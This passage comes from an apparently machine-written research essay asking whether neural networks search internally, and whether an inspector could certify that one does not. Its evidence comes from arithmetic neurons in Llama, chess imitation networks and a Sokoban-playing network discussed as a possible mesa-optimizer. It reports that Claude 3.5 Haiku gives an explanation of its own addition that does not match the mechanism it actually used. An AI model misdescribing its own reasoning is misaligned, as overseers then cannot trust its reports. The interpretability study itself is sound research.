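A later paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It represents the months on a circle of 12, but it does not find the answer by rotating that circle six places.

They showed this by moving activations between problems. When they inserted activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made it complete an unrelated sum with 14 or, oddly, 114. Insertions of this kind gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never the name of a month. In 63% of the cases where the model had answered a question about months wrongly, the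 insertion still produced the right sum (30 for "twenty months after October"), which showed that the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the result to a month.

The model had a method for adding, and its errors came from a later step. This matters for the argument about heuristics because people often take errors as a sign that a system has no real method.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition largely to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer instead cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups for dials with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. Each neuron contributes an arrow in some direction on its group's dial, and the arrows add up to one that points to the answer's position. The model also uses these neurons to answer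 questions about weekdays and hours.

### One mechanism at two levels

Two of the 28 neurons show how close the rival accounts are. One responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. Disabling both moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, so if the answer were 22, then 21 and 23 would become more likely. These neurons can be correctly described either as remainder heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues would list them, or as the two-position dial, as Feucht and colleagues describe them.

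Range heuristics fit the dials less neatly, but they may belong to another regular scheme. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B that handle the units, tens and hundreds separately. While the model worked on 347 + 231, they inserted the units group's activations from 261 + 512. They predicted that the answer would change from 578 to 573, taking its last digit from the second sum, 773. Such swaps changed the answer as predicted in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. A neuron that favours answers from 900 to 999 can then be seen as part of the hundreds group, representing the digit 9.

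The digit groups are not yet a complete algorithm for addition. When the inserted units should have carried a one into the tens, the model mostly changed the last digit without carrying. The groups are also very large, with about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonging to one of them. The comparison with heuristics rests on a small, informal sample, but it suggests that we may not have to choose between "heuristics" and "algorithm".

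Naming an algorithm too precisely can also create a disagreement. Zhong and colleagues found that some small networks use a method they call the pizza, which averages the two numbers' points on the circle instead of adding angles. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any number below 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. The networks use less exact information, since each neuron responds to a set of answers close together on its dial. The number of dials needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

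McCracken and colleagues compare this with breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the cells waiting to be explored in a linked list or a queue. Someone who saw only the low-level code might well report two algorithms.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, however, points out that a higher-level description can match a network too easily if the readings of its activations are flexible enough. Restricting the readings to linear ones prevents this. The restriction has some empirical support, since Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causally relevant variable non-linearly. Feucht and colleagues used linear readings, so this problem does not undermine their result.

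The periodic features explain addition well, but Nikankin and colleagues also studied multiplication and division, for which nobody has shown a comparable scheme. They see these features as only one part of a larger mixture. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also points out that a model could contain both heuristics and a general method. For addition, though, the heuristics look much more like parts of a general method than a substitute for one.

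### When rules add up to an algorithm

A commenter on the OthelloGPT post proposed a useful test: a list of rules is an algorithm that runs in parallel if a short description could generate the whole list. The individual rules may not reveal the algorithm. Engineers can build a circuit that adds binary numbers of any length in a fixed number of steps, but each gate performs a trivial logical operation, and nobody who inspected the gates one at a time would see any addition. Likewise, a program that checks moves in a loop would look like a mass of unrelated checks if all the checks ran at once, as they must in a transformer.

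A network could have 100 neurons that each cover one pair of final digits. One favours answers ending in 5 when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and another favours answers ending in 1 when they end in 4 and 7. Each neuron looks like a memorized fact, but a single rule describes all 100 of them: the neuron for final digits i and j favours answers ending in the remainder of i + j after division by 10. If 15 of the neurons were missing and 10 were wrong, the description would have to list 25 exceptions, and "bag of heuristics" would start to be the better name. The dials in Llama-3.1-8B have a short description with few exceptions. Nobody has found a comparably short description of OthelloGPT's rules or shown that none exists.

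In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe a language model's outputs as the work of coalitions of mechanisms, some crude, that can support, replace or override one another. Their example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, and another works out that it ends in 5. Neither gives the exact answer alone, but together they give 95. When asked how it did the sum, the model describes carrying the one, which does not match the mechanism it used.

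Queloz and Beckmann use the term "heuristic exclusion fallacy" for the mistake of finding a simple heuristic in a system and concluding that the system has nothing better. The heuristic may be part of a reliable coalition. They judge a coalition by whether its structure matches the task's structure closely enough to give correct answers across a stated range of cases. By that standard, a long list of rules with no short description could still be a sound way of doing the task.

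When judging what a network can do, the reliability of its combined heuristics matters more than their elegance. A short description of its computation is more useful for predicting what it will do with unfamiliar inputs, because the description implies an answer for cases that nobody has tested.

Language models appear to reuse heuristics across different wordings, which is further evidence against treating the heuristics as superficial. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and short stories, and found a compact set of important neurons common to all three forms. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. These neurons help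 produce the answer, so copying their activations may copy much of the answer, which makes the repairs less surprising. The overlap is better evidence that the rules respond more to the numbers and the operation than to the wording.

### From sums to plans

Arithmetic differs from planning because a sum has one right answer, and the model does not have to choose between actions by considering where they lead. Heuristics for subtraction are therefore weak evidence of how a network would choose a route or a chess move, and they don't show how much language models plan. The models in these experiments are also small by current standards, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models of different sizes learn different algorithms.

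The arithmetic results suggest how an investigator could wrongly certify that a network does not search. Nikankin and colleagues found no algorithm when they examined neurons in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence of one in the geometry of the same models' activations. Examining only neurons could similarly miss a search. In a network that ran breadth-first search on the four-by-four board, one neuron might mark b3 as three moves from the goal whenever c3 is two moves away and no wall separates them. A classifier of heuristics could correctly label every such neuron as a simple local rule.

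Looking for further circuits would not solve the problem, because a network may have several for one task. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment in which researchers looked 20 times in GPT-2, an early language model, for a small circuit that could do a given task, each time discouraging the reuse of connections from circuits they had already found. The researchers found several circuits with little overlap. Showing that one of these circuits does not search would leave the others unexamined.

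Finding that a model uses an algorithm, however, would not show that it searches. A model that adds by turning dials follows a definite procedure, but it does not generate alternative plans or compare them against an objective. Every language model ends a forward pass by scoring each possible next token, and the heuristics for 226 − 68 work by raising some of those scores. A definition of search that counted this scoring would apply to every language model, including one that had only memorized its answers.

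## The case that a policy can plan well without searching: chess from a single pass

A third group of researchers cares more about how well a network plans than about how it arrives at its moves. They think it makes little practical difference whether the search happened inside the network or months earlier on other computers.

### From a planner to a policy

The argument takes the form of a construction:

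1. Run a planner on many situations and record its choices.
2. Train a network to predict those choices.
3. Switch off the planner and let the network act.
4. Inspect the network and, if it contains no search, issue a certificate of no search.

The certificate would be true, yet the network would make almost the same moves as the planner. It would achieve the same results nearly as often, at least in situations like the recorded ones. The table of stored moves for the four-by-four board is the simplest case, since it contains no search but always gives a shortest route on its own map.

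The "if" in step 4 matters because, as Millidge accepted, a network might learn to predict a planner by planning. The construction only requires that some networks can predict the planner without planning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, built a learner that can easily be checked for search. Their planner played Super Mario Bros. with full access to the game's internal state, and simulated the results of future actions exactly. The learner consisted of four linear classifiers, for the left, right, jump and speed buttons. Each classifier only adds up weighted features of the last few screens and actions and presses its button if the total is above zero, so the learner can't be searching.

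At first, the learner played badly. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right in front of one. The learner sometimes ended up there and got stuck, and more recordings of the planner didn't help. Ross and colleagues therefore let the learner play, ran the planner on the positions it reached, and added the planner's choices to the training data. They named this procedure DAgger. After 20 rounds, the learner had learned to get past the obstacles and covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage, out of a total of about 4,200 to 4,300.

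### How much a small error rate can cost

A single mistake can take a learner into situations that the planner never visited, where its training is no guide. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that the planner reaches, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

J(learner) ≤ J(planner) + T²ε.

For T = 40 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 40² × 0.001 = 1.6, out of a possible total of 40. An error rate of 0.001 means an average of 0.04 mistakes in 40 steps. In the worst case, all of them come on the first step and each ruins the whole run, so the extra cost is 0.04 × 40 = 1.6. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be 0.04.

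In most tasks, mistakes do less harm than in the worst case. If the planner could recover from any single mistake while adding at most u to the total loss, the bound falls to uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. With u = 3, the bound is 0.12. DAgger helps because it trains the learner on those situations.

How a task awards points also matters. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that when the total payoff lies between 0 and R, the loss is at most on the order of R × T × ε. A chess game has a single result, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, so R = 1. Over the same 40 moves, the imitator gives up at most on the order of 0.04 points per game.

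Foster and colleagues also show that quadratic growth isn't inevitable when every step has its own reward. Suppose the planner always makes the same choice in the same situation, one network handles every step, and training penalizes the network for giving low probability to the planner's choice. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the upper bound on lost reward then grows only in proportion to T. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the share of possible reward that the imitator lost did not grow with the length of the task.

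### Learning from Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues applied the construction to chess on a large scale. They collected 15.3 billion Stockfish evaluations of positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and released them as a dataset called ChessBench. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move and estimated the chance of winning after it. Their largest transformer, with 16 layers and 270 million parameters, learned to predict which of 128 equal ranges each estimate fell into.

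In a tournament between chess programs, the network earned an Elo rating of 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish used to train it. With a gap of 412 points, the network's expected score against Stockfish is about 9%. The two were much closer on a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, where the network solved 95.4% and Stockfish solved 99.8%. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move matched the solution. Memorization can't explain this result, since only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the training data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, solved 95.6% of the puzzles using a tree search with 400 simulations per move.

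Ruoss and colleagues found that a nine-million-parameter version of this kind of network chose Stockfish's top move in only about 63% of positions. With ε = 0.37, the bound for a 40-move game allows a loss of 14.8 points in a game worth one point, so it guarantees nothing. The network probably plays well because many positions have several good moves and it usually finds one of them. The argument about certificates still holds, because it only needs moves about as good as the planner's.

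The number of layers made a large difference. The researchers varied it while keeping the number of parameters constant:

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

The low score with four layers is odd, but the jump at eight suggests that good play takes several sequential steps of computation. Doubling the depth from 16 to 32 layers brought no improvement. A network could use extra layers to run more rounds of a search, as with the spreading signal on the grid, or to build heuristics on top of other heuristics. We can't tell from these scores which it learned.

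### Won games that the network did not finish

The network sometimes failed to win when it had an overwhelming advantage. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves until mate, but the researchers recorded all these cases as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five had the same value in training. The network also receives the current position without the moves that led to it, so it can begin one winning plan and switch to another on the next move. In one game, a small version of the network passed up a mate in three for a mate in five. Longer games leave more chances for a mistake, and some winning positions ended in draws or losses.

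For games against people and bots, the researchers had Stockfish, a search engine, help the network finish won games. If the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish preferred. This does little to weaken the evidence, because the network had to reach the winning position first. Its difficulty finishing won games also comes largely from the training data, which could have distinguished quick mates from slow ones. The network's tactical errors are a more serious weakness. Strong players who reviewed its games found that most of its losses to bots came from a single tactical blunder.

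### Whether scoring every legal move is a search

The network behind these results takes a position together with one legal move and predicts the chance of winning. To choose a move, the surrounding program runs the network once for each legal move, typically about 30 times, and plays

argmax over legal moves a of Q̂(s, a),

where Q̂ is the predicted chance of winning. Taken literally, the definition of search covers this, although the program looks only one move ahead. A certificate for a single forward pass could still be valid, but a certificate for the whole program would be false.

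Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that avoids this problem. It learned by behavioural cloning, which here means predicting Stockfish's chosen move directly. The network takes only the position and, in one pass, gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves. The program then plays the most probable legal move. It still picks the highest number from a list, as a language model does when it picks its most probable next token. But it does not compare outcomes, because the numbers are predictions of Stockfish's choice rather than of the game's result.

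This cleaner version, behavioural cloning, was much weaker. Among the small networks, it solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for the version that scored every legal move, and its rating was 492 points lower. Part of the gap came from the data, because each position supplied only one best move but about 30 evaluations. When the researchers trained both versions on the same number of examples, the rating gap shrank to 252 points. They suspected that recording how Stockfish ranked all the moves, instead of only its top choice, would close most of the remaining gap.

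### Chessformer

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, trains its networks on this richer kind of record. Its policy network suggests moves and MCTS explores them. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, the network then learns to predict the share of the search that each move received. For example, if a search made 600 visits and spent 420 of them on one move and 120 on another, the network's targets for those moves would be 0.7 and 0.2. Training minimizes

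−Σ p(a) log π(a),

where p(a) is move a's share of the search and π(a) is the probability that the network gives it. The network thus learns in one pass roughly where a tree search would spend its effort.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a 191-million-parameter transformer in this way. Their design treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts the attention between squares to suit the position. They compared it with the largest ChessBench network in a new tournament and on the same 10,000 puzzles:

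| Network and method | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench, scoring every legal move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Chessformer, one pass | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, scoring every legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |

With a single pass, Chessformer was rated 75 points higher than the earlier network using one-move search and used less than a fiftieth of the computation, though it solved slightly fewer puzzles. This isn't a clean test of what Ruoss and colleagues suspected about behavioural cloning, because the architecture and the teacher changed as well as the targets. But it shows that strong play without tree search doesn't require scoring every legal move. Scoring every move still raises Chessformer's rating by about 90 points.

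In these results, "searchless" means that the program around the network does no search. Nobody has shown that the network contains no search, and researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside a related Leela network. Chessformer therefore shows that one forward pass is enough for strong play, but it doesn't yet show that a strong player could be certified as not searching.

### Master or grandmaster

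Ruoss and colleagues called their network's play grandmaster level because it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses the same label for a Leela network that won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master". They point out that Ruoss's ChessBench network is rated 2895 against people but only 2299 against engines, that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks in long games.

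Their caution seems justified. Part of the difference between the two ratings may come from people resigning lost positions, which bots don't do, and from bots punishing tactical mistakes more severely. The five wins are weak evidence too. If we ignore draws, a player rated 2400 would win five games in a row against a 2100-rated opponent about 44% of the time, and a player rated 2500, the rating required for the grandmaster title, about 62% of the time. But master strength is enough for the argument about certificates, because a chess master plans far better than most people and these networks play at about that level from a single pass.

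### Training beyond the teacher

Ruoss and colleagues note that their method requires a strong planner to imitate and is unlikely to produce a network much better than that planner. They take this as a reason not to expect sudden new capabilities from the method. If they are right, a policy that only imitates would be roughly as competent as a planner that already existed.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to go further by having a Chessformer-based Leela network learn from its own games. They argue that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one, because the way a search divides its effort among moves is only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't search. The training games also come from a stronger player, so the network reaches different positions when it plays on its own, as Mario did in front of the obstacles.

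Their method uses no tree search during tuning or play. The network chooses a move in position s, which leads to position s′, and the training program computes

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s),

where v is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the expected result for the side to move. The opponent is to move in s′, so 1 − v(s′) is the estimate from the first player's side. If A is positive, the move turned out better than expected and training makes it more likely. A penalty stops the network from abandoning moves that the original network found promising. Without a penalty of this kind, the network put 99.9% of its probability on one sequence of four opening moves.

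After 2,000 steps of tuning, the network's accuracy on 20,000 mate-in-four puzzles rose from 77% to 81%. To solve a puzzle, it has to preserve the forced mate at every move, choosing each move with a new forward pass. Before tuning, its accuracy fell as the mates got longer, from 99.9% on mates in one to 92.6% on mates in three and 58.0% on mates in five.

Overall playing strength hardly changed. The best version gained about 17 rating points, and some of that was probably luck, since the researchers had tried many settings. A version trained directly on puzzle solutions improved from 93.9% to 96.8% accuracy on a general set of puzzles, but its rating fell by 258 points. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor substitute for results in whole games. This also applies to the ChessBench network, which came much closer to its teacher in puzzle score than in rating.

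The self-play training mostly corrected near misses. In 71% of the positions that the original network got wrong, the right move was already its second choice. Training never recovered a solution to which the original network had given less than a 5% probability. The improvement came without search, but the network was choosing among moves to which it had learned to give substantial probability from an earlier search. The result is modest evidence that a policy can improve on what it learned from a search-based teacher, but not that it could have learned to play this well without one.

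### A game that a policy could not learn

The construction also needs the planner's choices to follow patterns that a network can learn. They don't in the following game. A player receives a random string and takes ten turns. On each turn the player adds A or B, and a program replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled version that nobody knows how to predict without computing it. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, begins with 1.

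About half of the 1,024 sequences win, so a planner can try a few and play one that works. But recordings of its choices would be almost useless for training, because the right choices for one string don't help with the next. A network that does no search should therefore win only about half the time, and a certificate that it does no search would limit how capable it could be at this game. In chess, positions resemble each other closely enough for a network to learn from the planner's answers, so we could infer much less about its ability from the certificate.

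## Whether networks that solve Sokoban and mazes are searching

An inspector must decide what counts as searching before certifying that a network does not search. The hardest case so far is a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers can describe much of its computation square by square, yet one group first doubted that it searches and later called it a mesa-optimizer.

### A Sokoban player with no planner built in

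In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The player therefore has to plan ahead, and the puzzle is hard even for conventional planning programs. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 board whose outer squares are all wall.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The networks learned from rewards alone, with no simulator for trying out moves and no structure copied from a planning algorithm. The best one, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It is recurrent, meaning it also carries activations from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one number per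 square of the board. Small tables of weights, called kernels, update a square's numbers mainly from those of the surrounding squares.

After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A value iteration network, the design by Tamar and colleagues with the spreading computation built in, solved 56%. An ordinary deep network without recurrence solved 96%, so we can't infer much from a high score about how a network solves the levels.

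Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly. Their approach measures planning competence but does not determine whether the network searches.

### Extra time before the first move

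The researchers gave the network more time by showing it the opening position repeatedly before letting it move. Guez and colleagues found that it then solved considerably more levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of DRC(3,3), and its success rate rose by 4.7% with six of these "thinking steps". The success rate fell slightly with more than 16 steps.

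The network also gains computing time by walking in circles. It loses 0.1 points for every step, but it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five moves of a level. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. The researchers also stopped the network just before it walked in a circle and made it wait for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves it had originally made after the circle, for 30 steps or more. When they retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, it replaced many of the circles with waiting.

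The extra thinking time mostly prevents premature pushes. On levels that the network could solve only with six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have those steps, which could block the way for the other boxes.

Extra time would help a search, but it would also help any method that works in rounds, including the spreading signal and stacked heuristics. The thinking time a level required did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it, which is weak evidence against an ordinary search.

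### Reading the plan from the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of a DRC network of the same design. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and chose actions influenced by them.

Researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the direction from which the player would next enter the square. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, but it did far better than a similar probe that read the board itself. The information therefore came from the network's own computation.

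The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Several routes grew at the same time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate over 15 extra rounds of computation. Bush and colleagues thought this strongly resembled bidirectional search, which explores from the start and the goal at once until the two searches meet.

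They then tested whether the network uses these arrows. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. In a second set of levels, they changed a box's route in the same way, which worked in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random patterns.

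The experiments show that the network forms plans and acts on them, but the evidence that it evaluates them is weaker. That evidence consists of examples in which the arrows first trace an obvious route that doesn't work and then change to a longer one that does. The change could be explained by the network evaluating the first route, or by a simpler process in which the route runs into a wall and fades.

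### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of that process in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, using the DRC(3,3) network that the group had trained for the 2024 paper. They inspected all 96 channels by hand. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave the square in a certain direction. In an idealized version, the plan to push a box down twice and then right twice looks like this:

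```
Board        Box-down     Box-right
B  .  .      1  0  0      0  0  0
.  .  .      1  0  0      0  0  0
.  .  T      0  0  0      1  1  0
```

The real network has several channels for each direction. Some hold moves up to about ten steps ahead and others hold later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channels can store the second push until the first is over.

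Some kernels respond to the picture of the board and start routes by putting small positive values next to boxes, targets and the player. Other kernels then extend these routes one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a route usually turns only when it can't go straight.

Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop a route from growing through them. The same extension kernels carry these negative values back along the route, which erases the squares that led to a dead end. On one 20 × 20 level, the route growing backwards from the target went up past a junction, turned and hit a wall. The negative signal travelled back, and the other branch at the junction grew instead and met the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall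 to be positive, the network kept a route that ran through the wall.

They repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as settling conflicts between routes.

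These conflicts arise when two short-term channels give different directions for the same square. Each channel then suppresses the others and the one with the highest value wins, which the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism. On a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at first, but one soon disappeared. When the researchers removed the kernels between the two directions, both routes remained.

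Leaving out many details, the rule for a short-term box-right channel at square x is roughly

new right(x) = squash[ start(x) + a · right(squares beside x) + b · turns(x) − walls(x) − c · rivals(x) ]

where start(x) is the signal from nearby boxes and targets, turns(x) is the signal from routes that could turn a corner at x, and rivals(x) is the strength of the other directions there. The weight a is larger than b, and "squash" keeps the result within a fixed range. Finally, the network copies the boxes' routes into the player's channels, adds a route from the player to the box, and reads off the next step.

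### Tests of the mechanism

If the path channels store the plan, clearing their memory should lower the solve rate more than clearing the memory of the other channels. The researchers reset the stored values at each step and let the network recompute them from the current picture. On levels of medium difficulty, resetting the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while resetting the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Resetting a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference in the number of channels explains only part of the gap.

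They also edited channels to make the network take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
| Player path channels only | 53.2% |
| Box directions, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
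| Player directions, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The first two results are weak evidence about planning because those channels come just before the output. The box channels are better evidence because they hold the routes from which the network derives its next step. The score for the player's channels is low partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

The most striking test used a 40 × 40 version of the level with the misleading junction, a board much larger than any in training. The original network failed because its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the routes by 1.2 stopped the fading, and the network solved the level. The main text of the paper gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that at 1.4 the plan on this level got stuck in a loop. The original output layer fits only 10 × 10 boards, so the researchers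 replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the last layer. This is a single hand-made level, but the repair worked because the researchers had correctly identified why the network failed.

### Candidates, scores and a choice

To count as searching, DRC(3,3) has to produce candidates, score them and choose by the score. It does produce candidates. On the level with two equal routes, both routes are present in the activations at the same time, and each is a possible plan for the box. Search programs also work with unfinished routes, so the network's candidates count even though they are often fragments and no part of the network has to hold a complete plan for all four boxes at once.

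It is less clear whether the network scores the routes. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a path channel to Q, the value of an action, because targets raise the strength, obstacles lower it, and the network picks the strongest direction. But the strength doesn't measure how much reward a route would earn. If it did, longer routes would score lower, since every step subtracts 0.1 points. To test this, they put two partly built routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

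The network therefore tends to take whichever route connects first, or the more strongly connected one if both connect at the same time. In ordinary play this is usually the shorter route, because each round extends a route by only a few squares. In a talk on the work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe what they found as "sort of a value function".

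This doesn't rule out a search, because breadth-first search doesn't measure finished routes either. It returns the first route that reaches the goal, which is the shortest because the program explores in order of distance. A definition of search that required a separate score for each finished plan would exclude one of the best-known search algorithms. DRC(3,3) explores in a much less strict order, so it isn't guaranteed to find the shortest route.

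There is little doubt that the winner-takes-all mechanism selects between routes, because the network doesn't choose between them when the mechanism is removed. When two routes are equally strong, the kernels favour some directions over others, such as down over right.

### A mesa-optimizer or a spreading signal

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network searches and that it proves mesa-optimizers that act in an environment can exist. They say it has an internal planning process and something like a learned value function, and that its objective differs harmlessly from the training reward because the objective omits the penalty for each step.

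A sceptic could accept every measurement and still conclude that the network only spreads a signal from square to square. Each square applies the same small rule to its neighbours' values, and no part of the network compares the results of two complete plans. The apparent backtracking is a negative number travelling along the same kernels as the positive ones. The objective is also largely built into the weights. The network marks where the targets are, but the kernels only ever connect boxes to targets, and nobody has shown that it could use the same machinery to pursue a different kind of goal. On this view, training did the optimizing and produced a clever but fixed reflex, just as a designer optimizes a bottle cap that does no optimizing itself.

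The point about local rules is weak, because a program can also run breadth-first search on a grid by updating each cell only from its neighbours. The points about the score and the objective are stronger. Hubinger and colleagues required an explicitly represented objective, and in DRC(3,3) the researchers found target locations and route strengths, but no measure of how good a finished plan would be. It seems reasonable to call the process a limited kind of search. "Mesa-optimizer" is a more doubtful name, because it suggests an objective that the network could carry into very different situations.

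The explanation also has gaps. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the channels and don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. A small change to an apparently irrelevant obstacle also sometimes changes the network's plan. They did find similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run. But all five networks have the DRC design, whose grid-shaped memory and repeated local updates suit a spreading process very well.

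### Filling in dead ends

Mazes require route-finding without most of what makes Sokoban difficult, because walking through a maze doesn't change it. If a maze has no loops, there is also only one route between any two places, so a solver never has to compare routes.

The post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a small recurrent network that learned on 9 × 9 mazes and could then solve a 33 × 33 maze. The network takes a picture of a maze and paints the route white. Its intermediate outputs suggest that it marks the start and goal as positive and dead ends as negative, then spreads these values through the maze. When all but one of the passages at a junction have filled in, the spread continues along the last one. If every incoming signal was negative, the junction becomes negative too. This process leaves only the route.

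The post's author calls this "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two places, but adds that its range of goals is very limited. The network deletes squares that can't belong to the route and never compares one route with another, so it isn't searching under the definition. An inspector who confirmed this account could certify that the network does not search, even though it solves mazes far larger than those it trained on.

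It is uncertain whether the network really fills in dead ends. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested DT-Net, which is a network of the same kind, and PI-Net, which has a different recurrent design. Both were trained on 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 pixels, all of which had no loops and started at a dead end. With enough rounds of computation, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 × 99. PI-Net did almost as well on smaller mazes but got worse above 59 × 59.

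Two other changes to the mazes reduced accuracy far more than increasing their size did. When the start no longer had to be a dead end, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. Adding loops also reduced accuracy sharply, and running DT-Net for longer didn't help.

DT-Net fails on mazes with loops in the same way as dead-end filling, which leaves a loop in the picture because it has no dead end. Breadth-first search would solve these mazes correctly. Over 143,000 mazes of various sizes, DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong. However, dead-end filling also works when the start has several exits, as long as there are no loops, and DT-Net often fails on such mazes. The close match therefore shows that DT-Net learned something very like dead-end filling on mazes similar to its training data,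 but not that it runs this algorithm on all mazes.

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on mazes with loops. Randomly removing as few as 1% of the walls greatly improved overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. As they added more loops to the training data, however, the networks generalized less well to larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match them to a known algorithm. The retrained networks could handle more kinds of maze, but nobody knows how they do it, so they lack the kind of simple explanation that could support a certificate for the original DT-Net.

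### Maps and goals without a known search

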